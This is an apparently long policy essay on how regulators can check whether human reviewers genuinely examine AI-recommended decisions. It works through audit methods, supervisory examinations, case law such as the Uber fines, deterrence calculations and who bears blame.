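> **Letter B.** Your payslips show that you earned €1,480 in March and €1,510 in April. Your employer's letter says that your normal hours will resume in June. The limit is €1,400 a month, so we cannot pay this benefit.

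Letter B looks like the product of a more careful review. An auditor can test that impression in four ways.

She first looks for near-identical texts. A simple program removes names, dates and amounts, splits each text into overlapping runs of three words, and divides the number of runs that two texts share by the total number of distinct runs in the two texts. "Your income is above the limit for this benefit" and "Your income is above the limit for your household" share five of nine runs, a similarity of 56%. The agency has sent the exact wording of Letter A to 9,000 other people, while Letter B has no close match.

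Repeated wording alone proves little, because many applicants have incomes above the limit and the same law applies to all of them. Comparing the reasons given in different decisions works best on the part about the applicant's circumstances. It is much better at detecting templates than thin reasons written by a language model, which can phrase the same reason in thousands of ways.

The auditor reaches a different conclusion after comparing the letters with the files. The payslips in the first file confirm that the applicant earned more than €1,400 in both months. In the second file, the April payslip shows €1,150, and there is no letter from an employer. The auditor finds no note of a phone call that could explain either statement.

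The decision log shows when each reason appeared. The reviewer of the first claim read the payslips for 12 minutes before she chose the standard wording. In the second case, the complete text appeared five seconds after the case opened, and the reviewer approved it 35 seconds later without opening a document. A careful reviewer may also paste in a complete reason drafted elsewhere, but has to open the file before basing a reason on it.

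Finally, the auditor asks both reviewers to explain their decisions. At the pace the agency claims, each handles 60 cases a day, so the auditor gives them the file and doesn't count a poor memory against them. She asks about things the letter leaves out, such as which document was hardest to interpret and what would have changed the result. The first reviewer explains that April's pay included holiday money and that the applicant was over the limit even without it. The second repeats the letter and cannot find the employer's letter it mentions.

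A reviewer can prepare for such an interview by reading the file the night before, so the auditor should choose the cases on the day. The auditor can also show the same file to a colleague who never handled the claim. If the colleague answers just as well after a few minutes, the reviewer's good answer is weak evidence that the reviewer studied the case at the time.

The first decision counts as human under the cap, but its letter is too vague to tell the applicant how the agency treated her holiday money, so the agency should write to her again. The second decision is AI-made, and the agency must reopen it because the applicant's real April income was below the limit. The applicant who received Letter B could have spotted both false statements herself, while Letter A gave its recipient almost nothing to check. Specific reasons therefore protect applicants even when they are no longer evidence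 that anyone reviewed the case.

If the model had read the second file correctly, and the payslip and employer's letter matched Letter B, the text would pass the first two checks. Only the log and the interview could then show that the reviewer had signed off without reviewing. If a script had opened the documents and waited, only the interview could show it. Interviewing reviewers about 400 randomly chosen cases, at ten minutes each, would take the auditor about 67 hours.

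The agency can make reasons informative again by having the reviewer record her provisional view before she sees the recommendation and the draft letter. She could still paste the file into an outside language model, so the agency would have to block such tools on reviewers' computers and check for text pasted into the note. Some reviewers would still use their phones, but retyping or photographing the documents would take much of the time they meant to save by skipping the review.

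## Examining a firm from the inside

The auditor who questioned two reviewers about their refusal letters needed access to the agency's staff. In a supervisory examination, the law gives a regulator that access and the right to demand files and inspect the organisation's systems. Bank supervisors have worked this way for generations. Data protection authorities have begun asking similar questions about human review, but a recent British inquiry depended on employers being willing to talk.

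### What British employers called decision support

Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers told the ICO how they use software to sift job applicants. Most thought the software only supported their decisions, but the ICO concluded that many were probably making solely automated ones. All the employers took part voluntarily, and the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* states that the work was neither an audit nor an investigation.

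Typically, the software scored each candidate's "fit" for the job. A hiring manager then looked at the scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand for the next stage. Employers regarded this as meaningful human involvement, but according to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

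One of the ICO's case studies describes software that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, so the same manager can make both human and automated decisions. A regulator who read only the training material would not have discovered the problem.

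The number of applications makes this behaviour likely. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. At three minutes each, one person would need 500 hours (more than 12 working weeks) to read them all, but only 50 hours to read the 1,000 highest-scoring applications. An employer that reviewed every candidate properly would lose much of the time the software was supposed to save.

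The inquiry explains how nominal sign-off arises in recruitment, but not how common it is. Employers with something to hide could decline to take part, so the problem may be worse among those that did. The ICO examined organisational processes, not what happened to candidates. It also named no employers or tools, so outsiders can't check its conclusions. It cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel professionals reported automating rejections entirely.

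The ICO then wrote to the employers it thought were probably making automated decisions and set a date for improvements. Sixteen have agreed to act on its recommendations, according to the ICO's *Next steps*. They can either review every candidate properly or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the legal safeguards. The second option will often be cheaper, and under a delegation cap it would at least make the reported number of AI-made decisions more accurate.

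The ICO audited developers of recruitment software, with their consent, before approaching the employers. It noted that many suppliers had not designed or marketed their scores for making decisions, but it later found employers using them to make decisions. An examiner therefore has to visit the organisation that uses the software as well as the company that built it.

### Requesting records

An examination normally starts with a request for documents. The examiner should ask for the organisation's policies and for records that managers made for their own use, such as budgets, performance reviews and the business case for buying the software. The example agency might have a policy that reviewers read every file, but budget eight minutes per case and pay team leaders a bonus for clearing the queue. Journalists learned about Cigna's and NaviHealth's practices from records like these, which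 an examiner could demand without waiting for a leak.

The case of the Dutch tax administration shows what a regulator can learn from a request for information. Since 2024, the Dutch Data Protection Authority has supervised the administration under an arrangement that combines checks with guidance, according to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025), a letter to parliament. In March 2025, the authority asked about the tools that select tax returns and taxpayers for closer attention.

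The authority's *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025) gives the administration's answers about more than 100 tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. The administration reported human involvement for over three quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and did not know whether the rest had any. It had carried out a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of the risks to people's data and rights, for fewer than 10%.

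The authority had to count the tools itself, leaving out duplicates and those no longer in use. Departments also seemed to interpret the same question differently. When a team of experts had chosen the selection criteria, some departments apparently called the basis "general experience" and others a scientific or legal justification. Summary figures from the administration could have hidden these inconsistencies.

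A report of human involvement also doesn't show that the involvement was meaningful. In its August 2025 letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the authority therefore urgently asked the administration for a plan to check all its selection tools. The checks would cover discrimination as well as human review. The administration delivered the plan on time in December, and the authority's *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026) called it a solid basis for improvement.

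But the two bodies still disagreed about what meaningful human involvement is. The administration's definition depended heavily on whether an official could judge if the software was right to select a case. In an annex to its assessment, *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, the authority said the official must also have all the relevant facts, be able to consider individual circumstances and have the power to change the result. If the authority had not read the definition, the administration might have checked more than 100 tools against a test that was too weak.

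The administration planned to finish checking the tools with the greatest potential risks by 31 December 2026 and then correct any faults. Meanwhile, the authority receives monthly reports and carries out its own follow-up checks. This is a practical way to deal with so many tools, but because the administration does the first round of checking itself, its conclusions will be only as reliable as the authority's follow-up checks.

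### Following one case through the system

Next, the examiner walks through a case from its arrival to the decision letter, using a test account so that no real applicant is harmed. She should do this twice, approving the recommendation once and rejecting it once, because a manual may list both options without showing how much effort each takes.

She might find that the example agency gives reviewers the power to refuse but has made it much easier to agree. Approval takes one click, while rejection takes six, a written justification and a team leader's consent. Reviewers have to log into a second system to read a payslip, and another button approves 40 cases together.

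The examiner should also find out what happens after a rejection. The case might return to the same queue with the same recommendation, or go to a colleague who is more likely to approve it. She should check that the test version matches the one the reviewers use, since the agency could show her one without the button for approving 40 cases at once.

### Sampling decisions and overrides

The examiner then chooses decisions to study in detail. American bank examiners have long used overrides of credit scores to make this choice. The fair-lending examination procedures that federal regulators issued in 2009 list relatively high override rates as a risk factor for discrimination. An examiner can sample the overrides, check who approved each one and why, and then look for similar applicants whom the lender treated differently. If a loan officer approved a white applicant below the cut-off because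 he had a steady job, the examiner would want to know why the officer refused a Black applicant with the same score and an equally steady job.

This method samples overrides to detect unfair use of discretion. Enforcing a delegation cap mainly requires evidence that reviewers used any discretion at all, so the examiner must also sample cases in which they agreed with the software. A sample of overrides alone would include only the cases in which reviewers were most active and would miss every sign-off given without review.

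Examiners can also study the scoring models. In January 2025, the CFPB reported on its examinations of lenders that used complex models, some with more than 1,000 variables. At credit-card lenders, examiners found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants and identified alternative models that might have reduced the disparities. Some lenders had not adequately checked whether the reasons they gave refused applicants were accurate. An outsider with only the refusal letters could not have found most of this. But the report dealt with discrimination and refusal notices, so it is weak evidence about whether loan officers reviewed applications. In April 2025, an internal CFPB memo announced plans to halve the number of examinations.

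Staff and medical reviewers for the US health department's inspector general examined 250 refusals to authorise care in advance and 250 refusals to pay, all from Medicare Advantage insurers during one week in June 2019. In a 2022 report, they found that 13% of the refused authorisation requests and 18% of the refused payment requests met Medicare's rules. Many of the wrong payment refusals resulted from human error during manual processing, such as overlooking a document, or from faults in the insurers' systems.

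The inspector general tested whether the decisions were right, not whether a doctor had actually reviewed them. Medicare requires a doctor or another suitable health professional to review refusals made on medical grounds. Auditors can check that person's qualifications, but they would also need a decision log to test the review itself.

### Watching reviewers at work

An examiner who sits beside a reviewer can better understand entries in the decision log. The examiner may see the reviewer call an employer or consult a colleague about a case that the system records as idle. The examiner may also see a reviewer open every document without scrolling past the first page. If reviewers describe their reasoning as they work, the examiner can learn which parts of the file they rely on and whether they understand why the software made its recommendation.

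Most people work more carefully when an inspector is watching, so the examiner should compare how long reviewers spend on each case during her visit with the times logged before and after it. She can also bring cases with planted errors to test whether the reviewers catch them.

Observation can also reveal the reasons behind an approval, which a log would not show. A reviewer may look through a complete file and then change her mind when the recommendation appears, without having any new information. The examiner can immediately ask her why. Her answer might show that she trusts the software too much, has misunderstood a rule or fears the consequences of disagreeing.

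### Interviewing staff in private

Reviewers are unlikely to describe pressure from a manager while that manager is in the room. An examiner should therefore choose the interviewees herself and see them alone. She should also speak to some former employees, who have less to lose. Useful questions concern particular events, such as when the reviewer last rejected a recommendation and whether anyone asked about it. She can also ask what happens to reviewers who finish fewer cases than their colleagues.

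The answers may reveal unwritten rules. Suppose six reviewers at the agency separately describe a team leader who reads out the names of the slowest people at a meeting each Friday. The examiner could check this against the weekly reports and the log. If those reviewers' handle times fall each week after the meeting, the examiner has good evidence that the practice discourages careful review.

Interviews take much longer than a questionnaire. The Dutch Data Protection Authority interviewed 32 people to study how the Dutch tax administration organises its privacy work (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026). It found visible improvements but also many remaining problems. The interviews covered how the tax administration manages privacy, not how it reviews individual decisions, but they show that a data protection authority can use this method on a large public body.

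Staff can be mistaken or resentful, and a manager may coach them beforehand. The examiner should look for details that several people mention independently and that she can check against records. To protect the people who speak to her, she should leave details that identify them out of the written findings. In a team of 25, a manager may be able to identify a reviewer from a single anecdote.

### Comparing the findings with public claims

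Finally, the examiner can compare her findings with the organisation's website, contracts and reports to investors. Patients suing Cigna and UnitedHealth cited promises in their plan documents. Investors may also have a claim, because American securities law forbids companies to mislead them about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has already used this law against false claims about AI. In March 2024, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed that its software used clients' data to help choose investments. In 2021, it admitted to SEC examiners that it had built no such algorithm, but it kept making misleading claims.

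The SEC's January 2025 case against Presto Automation is closer to the subject of human review. Presto sold software that took orders at drive-through restaurants. It told investors that the software eliminated the need for people to take orders, but people had to intervene in the vast majority of them. A company that falsely promised a doctor's review of every denial would be overstating human involvement, where Presto understated it, but the SEC could use internal records to disprove either claim.

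The theory is largely untested for false claims of human review. The SEC would have to show that the claim was important to investors, perhaps because signing off without review exposed the company to lawsuits or the loss of a government contract. A vague promise of "human oversight" would be harder to disprove than a promise that a doctor reads every file. The example agency has no shareholders, so a cap would need its own rule against false statements in the agency's annual return.

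### Doubts at the central banks

Some financial officials doubt that individual review should be the main safeguard. On 21 May 2026, Alexander reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered it more important to retain overall accountability.

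At three meetings with the Bank of England in late 2025, participants from banks and insurers said that the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of keeping a person in the loop. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several wanted risk managers to concentrate more on testing and monitoring whole AI systems and limiting what they can do. These are the views of firms that have an interest in avoiding the cost of individual reviews.

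A supervisor concerned with a bank's stability can reasonably prioritize overall accountability. If software makes bad loans, the losses will eventually appear in the bank's accounts, and the supervisor can hold senior managers responsible. But a person who wrongly loses a benefit may never appeal, so the agency may never learn of the mistake. Accountability at the top also can't satisfy a law that requires a person to judge each case, because an executive may be answerable for 600,000 decisions without having examined any of them.

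The two approaches are compatible. In October 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms' conduct, called for both human oversight and personal responsibility for senior managers, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The same article reports that 80% of the 105 firms that fully answered a Bank of England and FCA survey had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The British employers also described their hiring software as support for human decisions, so supervisors should check some of these firms' claims from the inside.

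### How many firms an examiner can visit

Suppose a full examination of the example agency takes 800 hours, including 200 hours to read 400 files. A regulator with 20 examiners, each working 1,600 hours a year, could carry out 40 examinations a year. If the cap covered 400 organisations, the regulator could examine each one about once every ten years. An organisation that had just been examined could then expect to sign off decisions without reviewing them for a long time before anyone returned.

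A regulator can reduce that risk by choosing some organisations at random, including ones it has recently examined, and visiting some without notice. It can use annual returns and capacity calculations to select others. The example agency's capacity calculation would make it an obvious candidate. Shorter visits might cover only the walk-through, a small sample and a few interviews, followed by a full examination if the results look suspicious.

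Examiners also need some people who understand the software and others who know what a careful review of a benefit claim involves. Such people are scarce. Participants in the Bank of England's meetings said a shortage of AI skills might be one reason firms' own risk teams were slow to approve new systems, and regulators presumably have to recruit many of the same specialists. The Dutch tax administration expected to hire outside staff to check its selection tools.

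A regulator with the legal power to examine firms may not use it. In January 2026, British members of parliament accused financial regulators of taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, which the Bank of England denied, according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*. Because much supervision is confidential, outsiders may struggle to tell which side is right. When the Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated logging and monitoring at the tax administration, parliament received the study in a confidential annex for security reasons, according to a briefing note from the administration (Belastingdienst, 2026). A regulator could still publish how many organisations it examined, how it selected them and how often it found people signing off without reviewing, without disclosing the organisations' security arrangements.

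## Bringing cases and setting penalties

A regulator that finds people signing off on decisions without reviewing them still has to prove it well enough to survive an appeal, then set a penalty higher than the cost of proper review. European authorities have little practice at this. Their best-known fines for automated decisions were against companies where nobody looked at the decision at all, which is easier to prove than sign-off without review.

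### The €825 million fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against the ride-hailing company Uber. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how customers rated them. It suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and closed them permanently if ratings stayed low. Complaints from 171 French drivers started the case, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

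The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the ban on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the authority's statement that "There was no human assessment here." In *Automated decisions* (2026), CNIL, the French regulator that received the complaint, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* adds that, according to the Dutch authority, any human review must be able to change the outcome, and that this was not the case at Uber. That could mean Uber carried out some nominal reviews, but neither regulator's summary mentions any.

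Uber disputes part of this. According to the report carried by CNA, it told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that people reviewed an account before Uber closed it for fraud. But Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reports that Uber "no longer" closes accounts permanently through automation alone, which would imply that it once did. Records of individual closures could settle on appeal whether it did.

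Uber also called the fine disproportionate because the practice affected few drivers. It said 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes temporary suspensions, and the authority has not published a total. If Uber's figure is right, it also weakens any argument that review was impractical, since spending an hour on each driver would have taken 126 hours.

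The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts the fine at about 1.85% of 2025 turnover, below the legal maximum of 4%. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reported no outcome of the appeal as of 4 November.

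### The reviews Uber could not prove

In an earlier case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's claim that people had reviewed its decisions. Four drivers had lost their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that software had flagged them and that two members of its risk team had then made the final decision. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that internal protocols required these employees to analyse other facts besides the software's output, which on paper was genuine review.

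In April 2023, the court rejected Uber's claim for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which its Kraków team spoke to a driver before deciding, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act".

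The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber said it had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this. That is a fairly low standard, since the interviewer may have had no power to change the result. An employee could also study a driver's trips carefully without speaking to anyone. A decision log showing which records the team had opened, and when, would have been better evidence than either the protocols or the interview.

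The court ordered Uber to give the three drivers information about the decisions. In October 2023, a lower court found that Uber had not properly complied in two of the cases and owed €584,000, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023). The penalty was €4,000 a day. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*, Uber had argued that it needed to protect trade secrets and that human teams had reviewed the decisions. Uber therefore owed the money for withholding an explanation, and the court had set no penalty for the symbolic review itself.

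The same appeal court ruled on Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, Ola's drivers wanted information about their fraud probability scores, their "earning profiles" and how the company allocated rides. The dispute was mainly about access to information, but access matters for proving that a human review was only nominal. Metikoš (2023) notes that scholars disagree about whether the right to an explanation covers every automated decision or only solely automated ones. On the narrower view, a company could claim human review and then withhold the information that drivers need to challenge the claim.

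### Italian delivery riders and Hamburg credit cards

In 2021, the Italian data protection authority fined two food delivery companies, Foodinho €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million. Foodinho, which belongs to Glovo, scored its riders and used the scores to decide who could book shifts first. Riders had no proper way to ask for a person to intervene or to contest the result. The authority fined Foodinho another €5 million in 2024, after an investigation prompted by the death of a rider in Florence. After his fatal accident, the company's system had sent him a message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms.

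Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in 2025. The company's software had refused credit-card applications from several people with good credit records, and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when the applicants asked.

| Case | Was the human absent or nominal? | Main evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch authority and Uber, 2026 | Absent, though Uber disputes this for permanent closures | Investigation of how the software closed accounts | Fine of €824.99 million, under appeal |
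| Amsterdam appeal court and Uber, 2023 | Nominal for three drivers, as far as Uber could show | No account of what reviewers did, and no contact with the drivers | Order to give information, then €584,000 for not complying |
| Italian authority and delivery companies, 2021 and 2024 | Mainly absent | Inspections of the companies' systems | Fines totalling €10.1 million and orders to change practices |
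| Hamburg authority and a financial company, 2025 | Absent | Automated refusals that the company could not adequately explain | Fine of €492,000 |

None of these five fines was based mainly on a finding that someone had signed without reviewing. Only the Amsterdam court rejected a company's claimed review, and it did not fine the company over it. The American settlements with debt-collection law firms came closer to punishing review in name only, but they relied on the law against deceiving consumers.

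Although these prominent cases are not a full survey of European decisions, they give companies little reason to fear a fine for nominal review. National Law Review concludes from the Uber fine that routine approval of a system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough. The European guidelines support that reading, but a case against a company that can produce a signature for every decision would be much harder to make than the one against Uber.

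### Who should have to prove the review

The Amsterdam drivers could not have proved what happened in Kraków, but they won because the court expected Uber to explain its own process. Dutch civil procedure normally requires the party that relies on a fact to prove it. Slides published by Zwenneblog (2023) include the question of whether one of the April rulings partly reversed this rule on the separate issue of which company was responsible for the data.

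A delegation cap should put the burden of proving review on the organisation, because it controls the logs, the software and the staff. If a review took place, the organisation can easily prove it with an ordinary log entry. To prove that no review took place, a regulator would have to rule out phone calls, paper files and conversations with colleagues. Affected people know even less than the regulator, as the patients who lost standing against Cigna found. An applicant should therefore only have to show that software recommended the decision she received. The organisation would then have to produce its evidence of review.

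This rule could punish employers for poor records even when their reviewers were honest. A computer failure, for example, might erase the evidence of a thousand careful decisions. This risk matters more for a large fine than for the annual count, because a fine is a punishment and authorities should normally have to prove the offence.

The law could set different burdens of proof for different consequences. Missing evidence would be enough to count a decision as AI-made and give the applicant a new decision. But to fine the agency for a false report, the regulator would have to prove that the report was false and that managers knew or should have known.

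By the capacity calculation, at least 180,000 of the example agency's signed decisions would count as AI-made. The regulator could base the fine on the 60,000 that the agency's reviewers could not have completed even at ten minutes each, because the agency cannot explain those by saying that its staff work fast. Its managers set the staffing level, so they could hardly claim they didn't know it.

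### How large a fine has to be

To review all 300,000 cases properly, the agency would need 38 more reviewers. At €60,000 each, going without them saves €2.28 million a year. If the chance of detection is 10% a year, a fine deters the agency only if:

0.10 × fine > €2.28 million

An agency with a 10% chance of detection each year will go ten years, on average, before it is caught. It will have saved €22.8 million by then, so the fine has to exceed that amount.

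The regulator with 20 examiners and 400 organisations to supervise could achieve roughly this chance of detection if it chose organisations at random and every examination exposed the sign-offs. The table shows how the minimum fine changes with the chance of detection.

| Yearly chance of detection | Fine needed to cancel the saving |
|---|---|
| 5% | €45.6 million |
| 10% | €22.8 million |
| 20% | €11.4 million |
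| 50% | €4.6 million |

The real chance of a fine may be lower than the 10% used in the calculation. PPC Land cites figures showing that the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of data protection cases from 2018 to 2023. Most of those cases were presumably far less serious than systematic evasion, so 0.03% can't replace the 10%.

Organisations may also expect to pay less than the announced amount. According to a May 2026 analysis reported by PPC Land, companies had overturned or were still challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines. If the agency expected to pay only 60% of any fine, the minimum would rise to €38 million. That assumption is pessimistic because many of the challenges will fail.

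The law may not allow fines that high. The GDPR's maximum for breaches of Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The regulator could not fine a company €22.8 million if it had the example agency's savings but a turnover below €570 million. Raising the chance of detection would help more. If examiners also cost €60,000 a year, doubling their number from 20 to 40 would cost €1.2 million and halve the fine needed at every organisation the regulator supervises. Checking staffing figures every year would further raise the chance of detecting agencies as obviously understaffed as this one.

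The calculation assumes that managers compare costs and risks. Some won't have noticed that growing caseloads have turned reviews into sign-offs, so they won't have considered the fine and it can't deter them. An early warning based on the capacity calculation would help their agencies more than the threat of a fine.

Fining a public agency is also difficult because the fine comes out of public money. The €22.8 million would pay for the 38 missing reviewers for ten years, so the regulator might do better to order the agency to hire them and fine it only if it refuses.

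### New decisions, suspensions and daily penalties

Fines don't compensate the people affected by the decisions. Drivers received no compensation from the Uber fine, so some are preparing a separate claim. Swissinfo's *Uber-Fahrer* reports that about 19,000 drivers are involved and that one organiser estimates possible claims of around €40,000 each. The total would be about €760 million, nearly as much as the fine.

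Ordering the agency to decide the cases again helps people more directly. Redoing its 180,000 unreviewed decisions would take 60,000 hours and cost about €2.25 million, almost exactly what the agency saved in a year. But if the agency had evaded the cap for ten years and had to redo only the last year's decisions, it would keep most of its savings. Older cases are also harder to decide well, because employers close and claimants lose their payslips.

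Sometimes people cannot wait for a new decision. In 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reactivate drivers' accounts within a week (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). It was a default judgment, so the court had not tested any defence from Uber. A benefits regulator could likewise order the agency to resume payments it had stopped without review, while a person examines each case.

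Suspending the software is more drastic, because without it the agency's 25 reviewers could decide only 120,000 of its 600,000 cases a year, leaving 480,000 people waiting. A narrower order could let the software keep approving claims but stop it from refusing them, or require the agency to remove the button that lets reviewers approve 40 recommendations at once.

Daily penalties put pressure on an organisation that ignores an order, provided they are high enough. At the €4,000 a day that Uber faced, the agency would pay €1.46 million a year, which is €820,000 less than it would spend on hiring. The penalty would have to exceed about €6,250 a day to make ignoring the order more expensive than hiring.

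Courts could also take away the profit. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises a claim against Uber over automated pay and ride allocation. The claim is for damages and for Uber's profits or the amount by which it enriched itself at the drivers' expense. Taking the profit doesn't require anyone to put a price on each driver's harm. But an organisation that only has to return its profits when caught loses nothing by breaking the rules, so the court would need to add a fine.

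The quickest remedy is to count a decision as AI-made if the agency can't prove that a person reviewed it, because the regulator can apply this rule to the annual return without going to court. Doing so would put AI's share of the agency's decisions at 80%. The agency will care about that figure only if exceeding the cap has consequences. The regulator could start by ordering the agency to redo decisions and hire staff, fine it for false reports, and restrict the software if the practice continued.

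### When the reviewer takes the blame

A signature can protect an organisation by making the reviewer responsible for the software's mistakes. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had neglected her job, but it required her to watch a machine for hours in case it made a rare mistake.

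Penalties for nominal review should fall mainly on the organisation and on the managers who set the workload or signed the annual return. In the settlement with Pressler & Pressler, the firm and two of its partners paid the penalty. A reviewer who has 2,000 cases to sign in a day can't fix the problem by trying harder, and fining her would give the agency an easy way to end the case.

The software could also give reviewers a button marked "approved without review". Decisions approved with it would count as AI-made, and reviewers wouldn't have to make false statements to get through the queue. Managers might discourage its use, but an examiner would notice if a team never used it on days when each member had 2,000 cases. The law would have to protect reviewers who used the button, just as it should protect those who say in interviews that managers pressured them.

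Reviewers should not have complete immunity, because experiments on automation bias suggest that people take more care when they must answer for their accuracy. They should still face ordinary discipline if they had enough time, information and authority and repeatedly signed without reading, or if they faked log entries on their own initiative. Before disciplining a reviewer, the agency should have to show how many cases it assigned her on the day in question and what happened to colleagues who worked more slowly.
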